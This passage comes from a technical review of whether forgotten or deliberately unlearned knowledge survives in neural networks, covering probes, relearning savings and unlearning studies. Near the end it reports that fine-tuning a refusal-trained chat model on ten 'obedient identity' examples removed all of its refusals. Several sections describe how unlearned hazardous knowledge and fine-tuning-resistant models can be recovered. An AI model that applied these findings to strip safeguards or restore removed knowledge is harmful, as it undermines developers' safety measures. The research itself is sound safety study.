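Lanzillotta and colleagues also prove a theorem about the late phase of training without replay, when the network fits the new data almost perfectly. By then the hidden activity for each new class has clustered around its average, and the readout weights point in the same directions as those averages. These directions span what is called the active subspace. Changing the hidden activity outside this subspace doesn't affect the outputs, so the gradient of the loss has no component there, much as a linear model's gradient has none outside the span of the new inputs. Only weight decay still acts there.

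The theorem assumes that the average activity of an old class lies entirely outside the active subspace. In the experiments, the part inside it did fall to nearly zero soon after each change of task. If m(t) is the old class's average at step t, and the late phase begins at step t₀, then

m(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) · m(t₀)

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay. Each step thus multiplies the old signal by a number just below 1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0005, that number is 0.999995, and the signal halves in

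ln 2 / (0.01 × 0.0005) ≈ 139,000 steps

Without weight decay it would not shrink at all.

Shrinking would not hurt a probe if everything shrank together, since the probe could use larger weights. What matters is the distance between two class averages compared with the scatter of individual examples around them:

separability = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² / (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2)

Part of the scatter lies inside the active subspace, and this part grows as the new classes move apart. It does not fade with the old signal, so it gradually obscures that signal. Weight decay therefore erases the old averages but also limits the scatter by stopping the new classes from spreading further apart. The theory predicts that with any replay, separability levels off above zero.

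On CIFAR-100, the ResNet used a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, which gives a half-life of about 69,000 steps under the formula. Each task lasted about 15,700 steps, so the signal would shrink by at most 15% over a task. Any large loss within one task must therefore happen mainly in the early phase, before the theorem applies. Lanzillotta and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out this phase and that forgetting probably begins there.

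The rate also depends on an approximation in the proof, which treats hidden activity as proportional to the weights. In a network of ReLU layers without biases or normalization, multiplying every weight by some factor multiplies the activity by that factor once per layer. With ten such layers, the half-life would be about 14,000 steps instead of 139,000.

The theorem applies to any class missing from the current training, including classes the network has never seen. In the experiments, the averages of old classes became indistinguishable in size, inside the active subspace, from those of classes not yet trained on. The theory explains why old classes can remain separable for a long time, but the separability it describes does not require the network to remember them.

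### A language model retrained on random answers

The experiments described so far gave networks new inputs to learn. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, kept the questions and changed the answers, which is closer to extinction. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on two-choice questions with correct answers, then continued training it on the same questions with the answer chosen at random each time. The tasks included science questions, common sense, grammar and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

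On some tasks, the model's accuracy on new questions fell to the 50% expected from guessing. On others it stayed high, such as 86% on one set of easy science questions. Zhang and colleagues then trained probes on a layer near the output to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. The probes did about as well after the model was trained on random answers as before, even on tasks where the model's own accuracy had fallen to chance.

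A third set of probes, on the original model before any fine-tuning, did about as well as the other two. The information had therefore come from pretraining, and fine-tuning on correct answers had added little that a probe could detect. Training on random answers suppressed the model's use of knowledge from pretraining, but the experiment could not test whether anything specific to the first fine-tuning survived. Zhang and colleagues also stopped the random training as soon as accuracy on new questions dropped below 50%, so they probed the model only soon after the suppression appeared. Other studies have used probes over much longer fine-tuning.

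### Borrowing layers from the earlier network

In *Forgetting is Not Erasure*, Chaudhury (2026) joined the early layers of a retrained network to the later layers and readout it had before retraining, rather than training a new readout. Between the two parts he inserted a small correction, which he calls a transport key. He fitted the key by running a few old-task images through both versions of the network and matching the two versions' activity at the join. In its simplest form, the key only rescales and shifts each channel (one of the feature maps that a layer of an image network produces).

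Chaudhury trained a ResNet-style network on half the classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the other half. Accuracy on the first half fell from 75.0% to 39.2%. Chaudhury then joined the early layers of the retrained network to the later layers of the network saved before retraining. When the join came after the first of four stages, the combined network scored 39.0% without a key and 72.1% with one, recovering 92% of the loss. When it came after the second and third stages, the key recovered 71% and 50%. When it came after the fourth, only the readout was from the earlier network, and the key recovered nothing (−1.7%).

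In the most successful version, three of the four stages and the readout came from the network before it had forgotten the old skill. The result therefore shows that the retrained first stage still supplied what those later stages needed, apart from a simple change of form. It does not show that the retrained network still contained 92% of the old skill. The failure at the fourth stage also does not prove that the information there was gone, because the old readout was fixed and the key could make only limited corrections. A linear probe can learn an entirely new readout, and in the experiments of Davari and colleagues, such probes recovered a great deal at that depth.

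Chaudhury's controls show that not just any inserted layer would have helped. In one test, the network learned the objects of CIFAR-10 and then house numbers, which cut its accuracy on the objects from 87.7% to 15.4%. With the join after the second stage, a key that could also mix channels raised accuracy to 64.4%. When Chaudhury broke the pairing between the images' activity in the old and new networks, the same kind of key reached only 18.4%. But no control used a first stage trained on the new task alone. Early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any photograph. In a small vision transformer, the combined network recovered just as much without a key (54.1%) as with one (54.2%), so retraining had hardly changed its first block in any way that mattered for the old task.

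### What a probe finds in a network with nothing to remember

A probe learns the old task from old examples, and its score reflects how easy the hidden layer makes that task. Testing the probe on fresh examples keeps memorized answers from inflating the score, which is essential when the layer has more units than there are training examples, as in many of Zhang and colleagues' tasks. But even a high score on fresh examples doesn't show whether the network kept the useful features from the old task or learned them from the new one.

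Some results suggest that probe accuracy on an old task comes partly from training on new ones. When Davari and colleagues trained networks with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, probe accuracy on the first task dropped and later rose, although the networks saw no more images from that task. Learning that survived from the first task could explain a slow decline in accuracy, but not the later rise.

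Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, measured how well a probe performs on a task the network was never trained on. They divided a set of small photographs into 20 tasks of five classes and trained a network on 19 of them in sequence. On the remaining task, a probe on the trained network scored 25 points higher than a probe on a network with random weights. Comparing a retrained network only with a random one would count a gain like this as memory of the old task.

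A better baseline is the probe's accuracy just before the network learned the task in question. Hess and colleagues use it to define relative forgetting:

relative forgetting = (P_learned − P_later) / (P_learned − P_just before)

A value of 1 means the network later lost everything it had gained from the task. The same formula works for the accuracy of the network's own outputs. For the sixth task, the hidden layer lost far fewer points than the output, but it had also gained far fewer, because it had already learned useful features from the first five. Both lost nearly all of their gain. The same was true for other tasks except the first few, where the hidden layer seemed to keep a sizable share.

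To find out whether that share was memory, Hess and colleagues trained a control network for each of the first nine tasks, using the same sequence with that one task left out. Right after the full network had learned a task, its probe accuracy on the task was 12 to 23 points above the control's. By the end of the sequence, the advantage had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points. On average it fell from 15.4 points to 1.0, so about 7% of it remained. The first task had given the largest advantage, and almost none of it was left. The apparently durable memory of the early tasks was mostly information that the later tasks also taught.

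Comparing a network with its control can detect retained learning. Hess and colleagues ran the same comparison on a network trained to keep reproducing its earlier outputs while it learned new tasks, a method called Learning without Forgetting, and this network kept a clear advantage over its control. The features that ordinary retraining destroyed were also useful. When they saved a copy of the network after every task and gave one probe the activity of all the copies, accuracy on the unseen task improved by 27.4% after the first task, compared with 9.3% for the single network. The advantage remained when they reduced the combined activity to fewer dimensions.

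This study's controls suggest that, in image networks trained from random weights, probes score well on a forgotten task mainly because of features that the other tasks also provide. Information specific to the old task largely disappears from the last hidden layer. The shared features therefore explain most of the gap the study reports between probe and output accuracy, although other researchers, including Lanzillotta and colleagues and Palit and colleagues, cite the study as evidence that probes recover what the outputs have lost. The experiments of Murata, Davari and Chaudhury lack this control, so their recovered accuracy is an upper limit on what the networks remembered.

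Complete overwriting has not been proven either. All nine final advantages were slightly above zero, although Hess and colleagues consider the errors too large to draw a conclusion. Their probes also tested only the last hidden layer and could detect only what a linear classifier can use. Traces of the old learning could survive elsewhere in the network or in another form, as the speech models' quick relearning of German suggests.

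## Is forgotten material relearned faster than material never learned?

Unlike a linear probe, which examines a frozen network, a relearning test trains the network further. If earlier training left the weights better suited to learning the old material, the retrained network should relearn it faster than a control that never learned it, even if neither can produce the material when the test begins.

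### Ebbinghaus's measure

The method is older than computers. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), described experiments in which he learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then measured how much work it took to learn them again. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* defines savings as

savings = (L − L_t) / L

where L is the time or number of repetitions needed at first, and L_t is the number needed to relearn the list after a delay t. Savings are 0.5 if relearning takes half as long as learning did, and 0 if it takes just as long.

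*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* reports that learning a list to one correct recital took about 31 repetitions on average, and relearning it 20 minutes later took 16, a saving of 47%. For lists relearned after 31 days, the figures were 29.4 and 28.2, a saving of only 4%. Psychologists value the savings measure because it can detect memories that recall and recognition tests both miss.

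Ebbinghaus compared relearning with the same person's first attempt. That baseline is less suitable for a neural network, because the training in between can change how quickly the network learns anything at all. A better baseline is the never-trained control:

savings = (steps for control − steps for retrained network) / steps for control

### The arithmetic network relearns

Hetherington and Seidenberg trained their network on the ones problems for 40 epochs and then on the twos for 40. Afterward, it answered only 12.5% of the ones correctly. Retraining raised this to 86.3% after three epochs and 97.5% after five.

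Most of this fast recovery need not be the return of an old memory, because over the first five epochs the network did about as well on the threes, which it was learning for the first time alongside the ones. The savings appeared only over a longer period, the first 25 epochs, in which the network made fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. This gap was much larger than the variation between the ten runs could explain.

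Hetherington and Seidenberg also retrained their word-reading network on TINT after 20 trials on PINT had worsened its pronunciation of TINT. Two retraining trials brought the error below its original level. This is weaker evidence of faster relearning, because they did not compare TINT with a similar word the network had never learned, and practice on a single word would probably improve any network's reading of it.

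They concluded from the savings that if a network keeps something of the old material, occasional reminders should be enough to maintain it. They therefore phased in new sets of problems while gradually phasing out old sets. The network still answered 91% of the ones correctly 35 epochs after it had last practised them.

How long a network takes to relearn its original data soon became a standard measure of forgetting. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (French, 1993) summarises a workshop at which all the speakers used this measure.

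### When retention and relearning disagree

Later research mostly returned to measuring retention, the score on old material after training on new material. In *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks*, Ashley (2020) notes that several influential studies relied on retention alone, and shows that retention and relearning speed can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

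Ashley trained a small network to tell handwritten ones from twos, then threes from fours, and then repeated both tasks. After training on threes and fours, the network classified only 8% of the ones and twos correctly, but it relearned them in 49 steps, compared with 117 the first time. Ashley also trained networks on the tasks in the opposite order, so that they learned ones and twos for the first time after learning threes and fours. This provides the control that Hetherington and Seidenberg lacked.

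| Digits | Steps for a fresh network | Steps to learn them after the other pair | Steps to relearn them after the other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and twos | 117 | 142 | 49 |
| Threes and fours | 106 | 123 | 47 |

For the ones and twos, savings are 58% against the network's own first attempt, which is Ebbinghaus's baseline, and 66% against the control. The first figure understates the savings because learning one pair of digits made the next new pair slower to learn. This slowdown also makes general practice with digits an unlikely explanation for the fast relearning. A control that had learned a third pair, such as fives and sixes, before the threes and fours would also have matched the total amount of training.

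With more repetitions, the ones and twos took 49, 27 and then 21 steps to relearn. Part of this improvement reflected better retention. After the network had relearned the threes and fours, it still classified 49% of the ones and twos correctly, compared with 8% a cycle earlier, so it began the next round of relearning with much higher accuracy on them.

Ashley found that four common optimizers produced significantly different amounts of forgetting, and that the results depended on the task and on how forgetting was measured. The training method that preserves the most performance may not be the one that lets the network relearn fastest.

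### Starting ahead and learning faster

A network can reach a target score sooner because it starts closer to the target or because it improves faster. Only faster improvement reveals something the network's output did not already show.

The two-weight linear model from the discussion of gradient descent relearns old material in fewer steps than a never-trained control only because it starts closer to the target. After retraining, its output for the old input was 0.64, while the control's was 0. Suppose both now train on that input with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error in either model. The retrained model starts with an error of 0.36 and gets below 0.05 in 19 steps, while the control starts with an error of 1 and needs 29.

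The same holds for any linear model under plain gradient descent. The outputs on the old examples determine every later change in those outputs, so two models that start with the same outputs relearn in exactly the same way. Savings that don't show in the outputs before retraining therefore require a hidden layer.

Because of its hidden layer, the earlier network with output uvx can behave identically under two sets of weights but learn at different speeds. With weights (u, v) of (3, 0) or (1, 0), the output is 0 for every input. The speed at which the output responds to an error is proportional to u² + v², which is 9 for the first set and 1 for the second, so the network can begin learning nine times as fast with the first set.

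However, the network with the larger weight would learn any other target faster too, so its speed doesn't show that it retained a particular answer. Faster relearning is evidence of a specific memory only if the control has had the same chance to acquire everything else that speeds up learning. The comparison also has to account for any performance that survived the retraining.

### Teaching a fact, withholding it or teaching it wrongly

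Zhou designed the three histories described earlier to separate memory of a fact from familiarity with its wording. One of the 576 invented facts is that Myrorak's element is zoridium. In the LEARNED history, the model reads this fact and an unrelated one about Myrorak's registry code. In CONTROL, it reads the registry code and that zoridium is the element of something else, Dalooq. In WRONG, it reads that Myrorak's element is queltrium, which gives it practice with the question but not with the right answer.

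The facts covered six relations, such as "element". Each relation had eight possible answers, and each answer had twelve names. Zhou excluded any fact whose answer the model already ranked first. Zhou used 384 of the 576 facts to develop the procedure and kept 192 for the final test.

After the models had trained on a stream of other new facts, Zhou gave each of them the same two statements of the old fact and tested it with differently worded questions. The score was the log-odds of the right answer:

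score = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the right answer's share of the total probability that the model gave to the eight possible answers. To remove any head start, Zhou subtracted the score before relearning from the score after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, and averaged the five gains. For each fact,

savings = average gain in LEARNED − average gain in CONTROL

This measure is a difference in progress, in nats (the unit of natural logarithms), whereas Ebbinghaus's is a fraction of the work.

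Zhou ran the main test after 100 steps of training on the new facts, when the taught model had lost most of its lead. Mean savings were 0.177 nats, and the intervals for all three training runs lay above zero. This means relearning raised the odds of the right answer by a factor about 1.19 times as large in the taught model as in the control. The main experiment compared only the taught model (LEARNED) and the control (CONTROL), and a second experiment added a third condition, WRONG.

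| Comparison | Mean savings (nats) | Runs clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|
| LEARNED and CONTROL, main experiment | 0.177 | 3 of 3 |
| LEARNED and CONTROL, second experiment | 0.170 | 2 of 3 |
| WRONG and CONTROL | −0.002 | 0 of 3 |
| LEARNED and WRONG | 0.171 | 3 of 3 |

If practice with the question explained the savings, WRONG should also have beaten CONTROL, but it did not. This control is imperfect because learning a wrong answer might help by making the question familiar and hurt by supplying a competing answer, and the two effects could cancel. Zhou therefore treats the difference between LEARNED and WRONG as an upper limit on what the correct link itself contributed. Training on the question without settling on any one answer would be a better test.

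The greater difficulty is that the taught model forgot only part of the material, and its remaining lead over the control was larger than the savings. Subtracting each model's starting score removes this lead only if a model's progress does not depend on its starting score. It clearly does in the extreme case where nothing has been forgotten. Measured savings were then −4.89 nats, because the taught model had almost nothing left to gain.

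Zhou tried to correct for this by comparing taught and untaught facts with similar starting scores. The estimated savings rose to between 0.22 and 0.26 nats, so the remaining lead had probably made the advantage look smaller than it was. The correction accounts only for the differences in behaviour that Zhou measured, and it is reliable only where the starting scores of taught and untaught facts overlap.

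In a secondary analysis, Zhou converted the advantage into training updates. For facts that the model had never seen in any form, the median time to reach a 90% probability was just under four updates. The taught model reached that level about 0.69 updates sooner than the control, which is about 18% of the updates needed to learn a new fact. This figure is less reliable than the main result because it is smaller than one update, Zhou had to estimate it from measurements taken after two and four updates, and the new facts came from a separate pool. It also includes the head start, since a model that begins with a higher probability is already closer to 90%.

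Zhou tested the models at different points from 50 to 250 steps into the stream, and the savings stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 nats. The taught model's lead at the output shrank and then partly returned, so its size was a poor guide to how much faster the model would relearn. With a single model and three training runs, Zhou cannot rule out a slow decline in the savings.

### Relearning a lost language

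The speech models of Plantinga and colleagues had forgotten far more of the old material. After the models learned French, almost none of their German was left at the output. The researchers then trained them on German again and counted the steps until the models correctly predicted 70% of the next pieces of text.

Models that had once learned German needed 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and 12.8% fewer than models that had learned English before French. Both figures have a margin of error of about two percentage points. They imply that early English saved only about 2% of the steps, so nearly all of the advantage came from having learned German. The difference between the two histories was less clear in the similarity scores.

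To find the source of the advantage, Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between the models that had learned German and those that had learned only French. After each exchange, they briefly trained the connections at the edges of the transplanted layers on French so the parts would work together. The advantage shrank most when they exchanged the lowest four of the twelve sound-processing layers. They write in the abstract that it disappeared, but in the detailed results they report only that this exchange left the smallest gap.

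Linear probes also identified the sounds of a lost language more accurately in models that had learned it first than in models with a different first language. This advantage appeared in the lower and middle layers but not in the highest. The models probably retained a way of processing German sounds rather than a store of German words. This is still information specific to the old learning, but it is much less than the whole skill.

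Plantinga and colleagues designed the experiment to model international adoption. They cite studies of people born in Korea and raised in Sweden or the Netherlands, who had no conscious memory of Korean but relearned its sound distinctions unusually quickly. But the adoptees in Sweden did worse than non-adopted Swedish speakers at judging Korean grammar.

Researchers often attribute such lasting effects to a critical period, a stage of development when the brain is especially easy to change. The speech models had no critical period. Plantinga and colleagues also removed the usual reduction in learning rate late in training, so the early learning could not survive merely because the weights had become harder to change. Such savings can therefore arise without biological maturation, though the experiment cannot show that they do in people. The study did not test grammar, and its models received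 no speech in their first language between the switch and the relearning test, whereas adoptees may have some contact with theirs.

### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

In the experiments described so far, forgetting was a side effect of learning something else. Unlearning methods instead retrain a model to remove particular knowledge, such as personal data or information that could help someone build a weapon. If the model still holds the knowledge, further training may recover it, so relearning has become a common test of whether these methods work.

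Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by how the weights after unlearning would differ if the model had learned a different fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but it could have been founded in 1949 and the model could have learned that date instead. If the weights after unlearning would then be predictably different, they still hold information about the date. If they would differ only by the random variation between training runs, the information is gone, meaning that the weights and the answer have zero mutual information. This is close to the definition of overwriting used here, but it compares models that learned different answers instead of comparing a taught model with an untaught one.

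Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time is hard to interpret without a baseline, because no particular number of training steps separates hidden knowledge from newly learned knowledge. They therefore measured how much accuracy on the unlearned facts returned after training on other material. They tested three unlearning methods on facts from the model's original training. With each method, the model regained at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had not been through unlearning. Much of the lost accuracy returned even when they made unlearning aggressive enough to badly damage the model's other knowledge.

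The 88% is not strictly the fraction of facts retained, because the questions were multiple-choice and guessing alone would get some right. But a figure that high makes it unlikely that unlearning had erased most of the facts.

The results were different for facts the model had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birth years for invented people, then applied the same three methods. After two of them, the model recovered less than 35% of the comparison model's accuracy. A model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same kind of training, so there is little sign that anything had survived. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes more superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, experiments on newly taught facts may underestimate how well older knowledge survives. However, they tried only one such set of facts.

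Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came closest to removing the head start. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When both models were trained on Korean afterward, the one that had learned it before improved much faster.

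A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only model. It also matched that model's outputs, but it learned Korean at about the same rate as that model. The bilingual model's advantage in learning Korean therefore came from weights shaped by its earlier training, not from imitation.

The bilingual model had also trained on twice as much text as the English-only one, so the extra training could explain part of its speed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in an arithmetic experiment that avoided this problem. One model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, while its control received extra English text in place of the multiplication and division. The first model relearned multiplication and division faster than the control learned them, even though the two models' outputs had matched before relearning.

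Both experiments concern broad skills, so they do not show that a model keeps individual facts in the same way. The imitation training also differed from ordinary retraining because it directly trained the model's responses to the old material, so it is a better analogy for extinction than for forgetting as a side effect. It shows that training can change a network's responses to old inputs almost completely and still leave the original responses easy to restore.

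In further experiments, Lee and colleagues partly replaced a model's weights with random values before training it to regain its permitted abilities. The more they damaged the weights, the more slowly the model relearned the unwanted skill, and the closer it came to a model that had never had it. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by a member of the team, suggests that ordinary unlearning leaves most of the skill's supporting structure in place, so later training only has to reconnect it to the output. The account offers this as an intuition rather than a proof, and adds that damaging the weights does not by itself guarantee that a skill is gone.

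According to *distillation robustifies unlearning*, an online discussion of the study, even the control model, which had never been taught multiplication or division, reached 50% on them after the most effective retraining. Without this control, someone who saw an unlearned model reach 50% might conclude that the skill had been hidden all along.

By 2026, relearning had become an established test of unlearning, and most researchers accepted that lost behaviour can return quickly. Predicting what will return remains an open problem. Zhou cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, which found that signs of surviving knowledge inside a model predicted how much different models would recover, but not reliably which individual facts would come back.

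### What the size of a saving means

The percentage saved depends on the target error, so a saving of 14% or 18% does not mean that this share of the old learning survived. In the linear example, the retrained model kept 64% of what it had learned about the old input, compared with its control, and had a head start of about ten steps whatever the target. The control needed 29 steps to bring the error below 0.05, so the saving was about a third. If the target error were 0.001, the control would need 66 steps, and the same ten steps would be a saving of only 15%.

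In networks with hidden layers, the result also depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the examples used for relearning. Zhou cautions that the 18% figure applies to one relearning procedure and is not a fixed property of the facts or the model. We therefore cannot conclude from the 14% for German and the 66% for Ashley's digits that the digit network remembered more.

Faster relearning also does not show what form the surviving information takes. Relearning supplies the correct answer again, so a network could relearn faster because it has useful features or a well-placed starting point, even if it could not produce the answer by itself. Zhou's controls make it likely that the link between name and answer left some specific trace, but they do not show where the trace is in the weights or that it still encodes the answer.

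If the old behaviour has gone, faster relearning in a well-controlled comparison at least partly meets the definition of suppression. Lee and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of this kind, because their networks behaved almost identically before relearning began.

If a network relearns forgotten material no faster than it would learn new material, the knowledge may be gone, but there are other possible explanations. A competing answer can slow relearning even if part of the original memory survives. Retraining can also make a network slower to learn in general, and some methods of protecting models are designed to do this. Deeb and Roger tested a model that its developers had made resistant to fine-tuning. By searching widely enough through training settings, they raised its accuracy to the level the original model reached after the same treatment. Slow relearning may therefore only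 mean that the test used the wrong settings.

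## Can old learning come back without being retaught?

Relearning tests train the network on the old answers again. If a network recovers an old answer without this retraining, the information must have survived in the weights or come from training on other items. Researchers can largely rule out the other items as a source by using random associations or invented facts, because learning one of these doesn't help the network predict another.

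### Retraining only some of the old items

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Hinton and Plaut trained a network with 100 hidden units on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns until it had learned them all. Training on five new pairs then damaged its performance on the old ones. When they retrained the network on half of the old pairs, its performance on the other half at first improved almost as much. The effect appeared even when they retrained it on only 10 of the 100 old pairs.

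All the pairs share the same weights, so disturbing the weights damages many pairs at once, and correcting the damage for some pairs can partly correct it for the rest. Suppose the earlier two-weight linear model, with inputs x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (0.6, 0.8), has reached the weights (1, −0.75), which give the right outputs of 1 and 0. Forgetting then moves the weights to (0.6, −0.95), where the outputs are 0.6 and −0.4. Retraining on x1 alone changes the weights to (1, −0.95), which also reduces the error on x2 from 0.4 to 0.16.

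A different disturbance can have the opposite result. Starting from (0.6, −0.35), retraining on x1 increases the error on x2 from 0.08 to 0.32. But if the disturbance is equally likely to point in any direction, a small step of retraining on x1 reduces the error on x2 about 70% of the time. Complete retraining on x1 reduces the squared error on x2 by 36% on average, which is the square of the overlap between the two inputs.

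Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of the effect for a network without hidden units whose weights have received random noise. With random inputs of zeros and ones, retraining on k old items initially improves each of the others by this fraction of the improvement in a retrained item:

0.25k / (1 + 0.25(k − 1))

The fraction is 0.94 for 50 items and 0.77 for 10. It falls as retraining continues, because the retrained items soon have little error left, and the remaining disturbance lies in directions that retraining on those items cannot correct.

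Hinton and Plaut also gave each connection a second, "fast" weight that learned quickly and decayed towards zero. Retraining the fast weights on a few old pairs temporarily cancelled the interference, and the new pairs would return once the fast weights decayed. One network could therefore hold both sets of associations and switch between them.

Some of the improvement in unpractised items could be generalization, where retraining on some items improves performance on others even if the network had never learned those others. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, separated this effect from the recovery of old learning. They found recovery without generalization in networks with hidden units, but not in networks without them. They also found more recovery when retraining moved the weights further back towards their old values.

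Whether old learning comes back also depends on how the network forgot it. In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp proved that unpractised items recover because the network stores associations across shared weights, and that recovery becomes more likely as the number of weights grows. Their proof assumes that the weights drifted in random directions. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) proved that if all the weights of a linear network instead shrink towards zero, relearning some associations makes the others worse on average. The harm grows with the square of the fraction by which the weights have shrunk.

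In the two-weight model, retraining on x1 can make the output for x2 worse. Halving the trained weights gives (0.5, −0.375), which still produces the correct output of 0 for x2, but retraining on x1 then changes that output to 0.3. A never-trained control with weights of (0, 0) does worse, with its output for x2 rising from 0 to 0.6 when it learns x1. An improvement in unpractised random items is therefore a sign of earlier learning, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the learning is gone.

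People sometimes show the same effect. Stone and Jupp describe an experiment in which participants learned a scrambled keyboard layout, partly forgot it and then relearned the positions of some letters. Their memory for the other positions also improved. Not all studies find this, and showing people part of a learned list can even make the rest harder to recall.

### Training on unrelated items

Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, went further than Hinton and Plaut by retraining the network without any of the old items. They used the same kind of network and the same number of random pairs. They first trained the network on 100 pairs (task A), then disturbed it by training it on five new pairs (task B), and finally trained it on another five new pairs (task C).

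When Harvey and Stone disturbed the weights by training on task B, performance on task A improved after the first epoch of training on task C in 241 of 380 runs (63.4%). The share of runs showing improvement fell below half after the fifth epoch. When they disturbed the weights with random noise instead, 65.3% of runs improved after the first epoch, and the share stayed above half for all 50 epochs.

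Their explanation relies on the fact that unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Let r be the distance from the weights that solved A to the disturbed weights, and d the distance from the weights that solved A to a solution for C. If training moves the weights in a straight line towards C, then after a fraction t of the journey,

distance from A² = (1 − t)² r² + t² d²

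For small t, the first term falls faster than the second rises, so the weights initially get closer to A. If C is three times as far from A as the disturbed weights are, the distance to A is shortest a tenth of the way along, where it is only 5% less than at the start. A fifth of the way along, the distance is back to its starting value. The geometry therefore predicts that unrelated training usually helps a little at first and then does harm.

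The effect was weaker than predicted, which Harvey and Stone attribute to their simplifying assumptions. Real training does not follow a straight line, many different sets of weights may solve task C, and training on B does not disturb the weights in a random direction. Harvey and Stone report how often performance improved but not by how much.

Geoffrey Hinton suggested an explanation that requires no surviving memory. Training on C might make the network's outputs less extreme, which would reduce the squared error of wrong answers. The experiment cannot rule this out because it had no control network that had never learned A. It is weaker evidence of hidden learning than the recovery Hinton and Plaut found.

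### Changing the prompt or restoring the task

A language model can also regain an ability without further training. Palit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, which found that a different prompt can restore abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so unless the new prompt supplies the answer, the model must still have had the ability. The effect loosely resembles renewal in animals, where a change of setting brings back an extinguished response.

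A little training on the form of a task can also bring back old learning. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that when performance drops, the model has often lost "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task, rather than the knowledge itself.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, and finally trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last phase, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. It later rose to about 20%.

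To test whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps answered nearly all of the test questions correctly, and a copy from the end of the last phase still answered 96% correctly. Because the facts were invented, the training half could not have taught the model the answers to the test half, so the facts had been in the model throughout and retraining had restored its ability to answer questions about them.

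The surviving facts came from the first phase of training. The question-answering phase had added little except the ability to answer questions in that form, and the later training damaged that ability. In the first 150 steps of that later training, the weights changed along nearly the same directions as they had while the model was learning to answer the old questions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these steps undid the earlier fine-tuning. If so, the facts were suppressed partly because the learning that gave access to them was overwritten.

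Keeping the lowest layers fixed during the last phase raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% without stored data. The other methods tested without stored data reached at most 22%.

Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in the chatbot version of Llama 2, which its developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity reduced its refusal rate on a standard test from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. This result is less conclusive because ten examples might also be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it, and the study did not test this.

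### The drop at a change of task

A network's performance on an old task can also fall sharply when it starts a new one, then recover as training continues. Researchers overlooked this for years because they usually tested networks only at the end of each task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested networks after every update and named the temporary drop the stability gap.

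In one experiment, a network learned 20 sets of image classes in turn while replaying some stored examples of the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier sets averaged 0.5% at their lowest points, but by the end the network's average accuracy over all the sets was 32.9%. The drop is deeper when the tasks differ more. For handwritten digits that rotated between tasks, increasing the rotation from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by only 6.6 points, but the minimum accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

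When a network trained with replay begins a new task, it already fits the stored examples from earlier tasks almost perfectly, so their gradient is close to zero and the new examples determine nearly every step. As the network gets worse on the stored examples, their gradient grows and it learns them again. This recovery does not show that the network kept anything hidden. De Lange and colleagues therefore conclude that replay protects old learning at least partly by reteaching it.

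The same drop has also been found with methods that don't store any old examples. But those methods pull the network back towards a saved copy of its earlier weights or outputs, so the old solution is still available outside the current weights. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that the drop appears even when a network replays all of the old data.

*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply and then partly or fully recovered in four algorithms that learn from rewards. This also happened when the algorithms kept their stored experience across tasks. For two of them, weights on the straight line between saved versions of the network performed about as well on the first task as the saved versions did. The drop therefore resulted from the path training took between the old and new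 weights, and was avoidable.

### Recovery before an item returns

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found that a model can recover forgotten material before it sees that material again. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten gradient steps on each, and repeated the sequence five times. In the second round, the loss on the first article rose until the model reached about the 60th article, then began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten.

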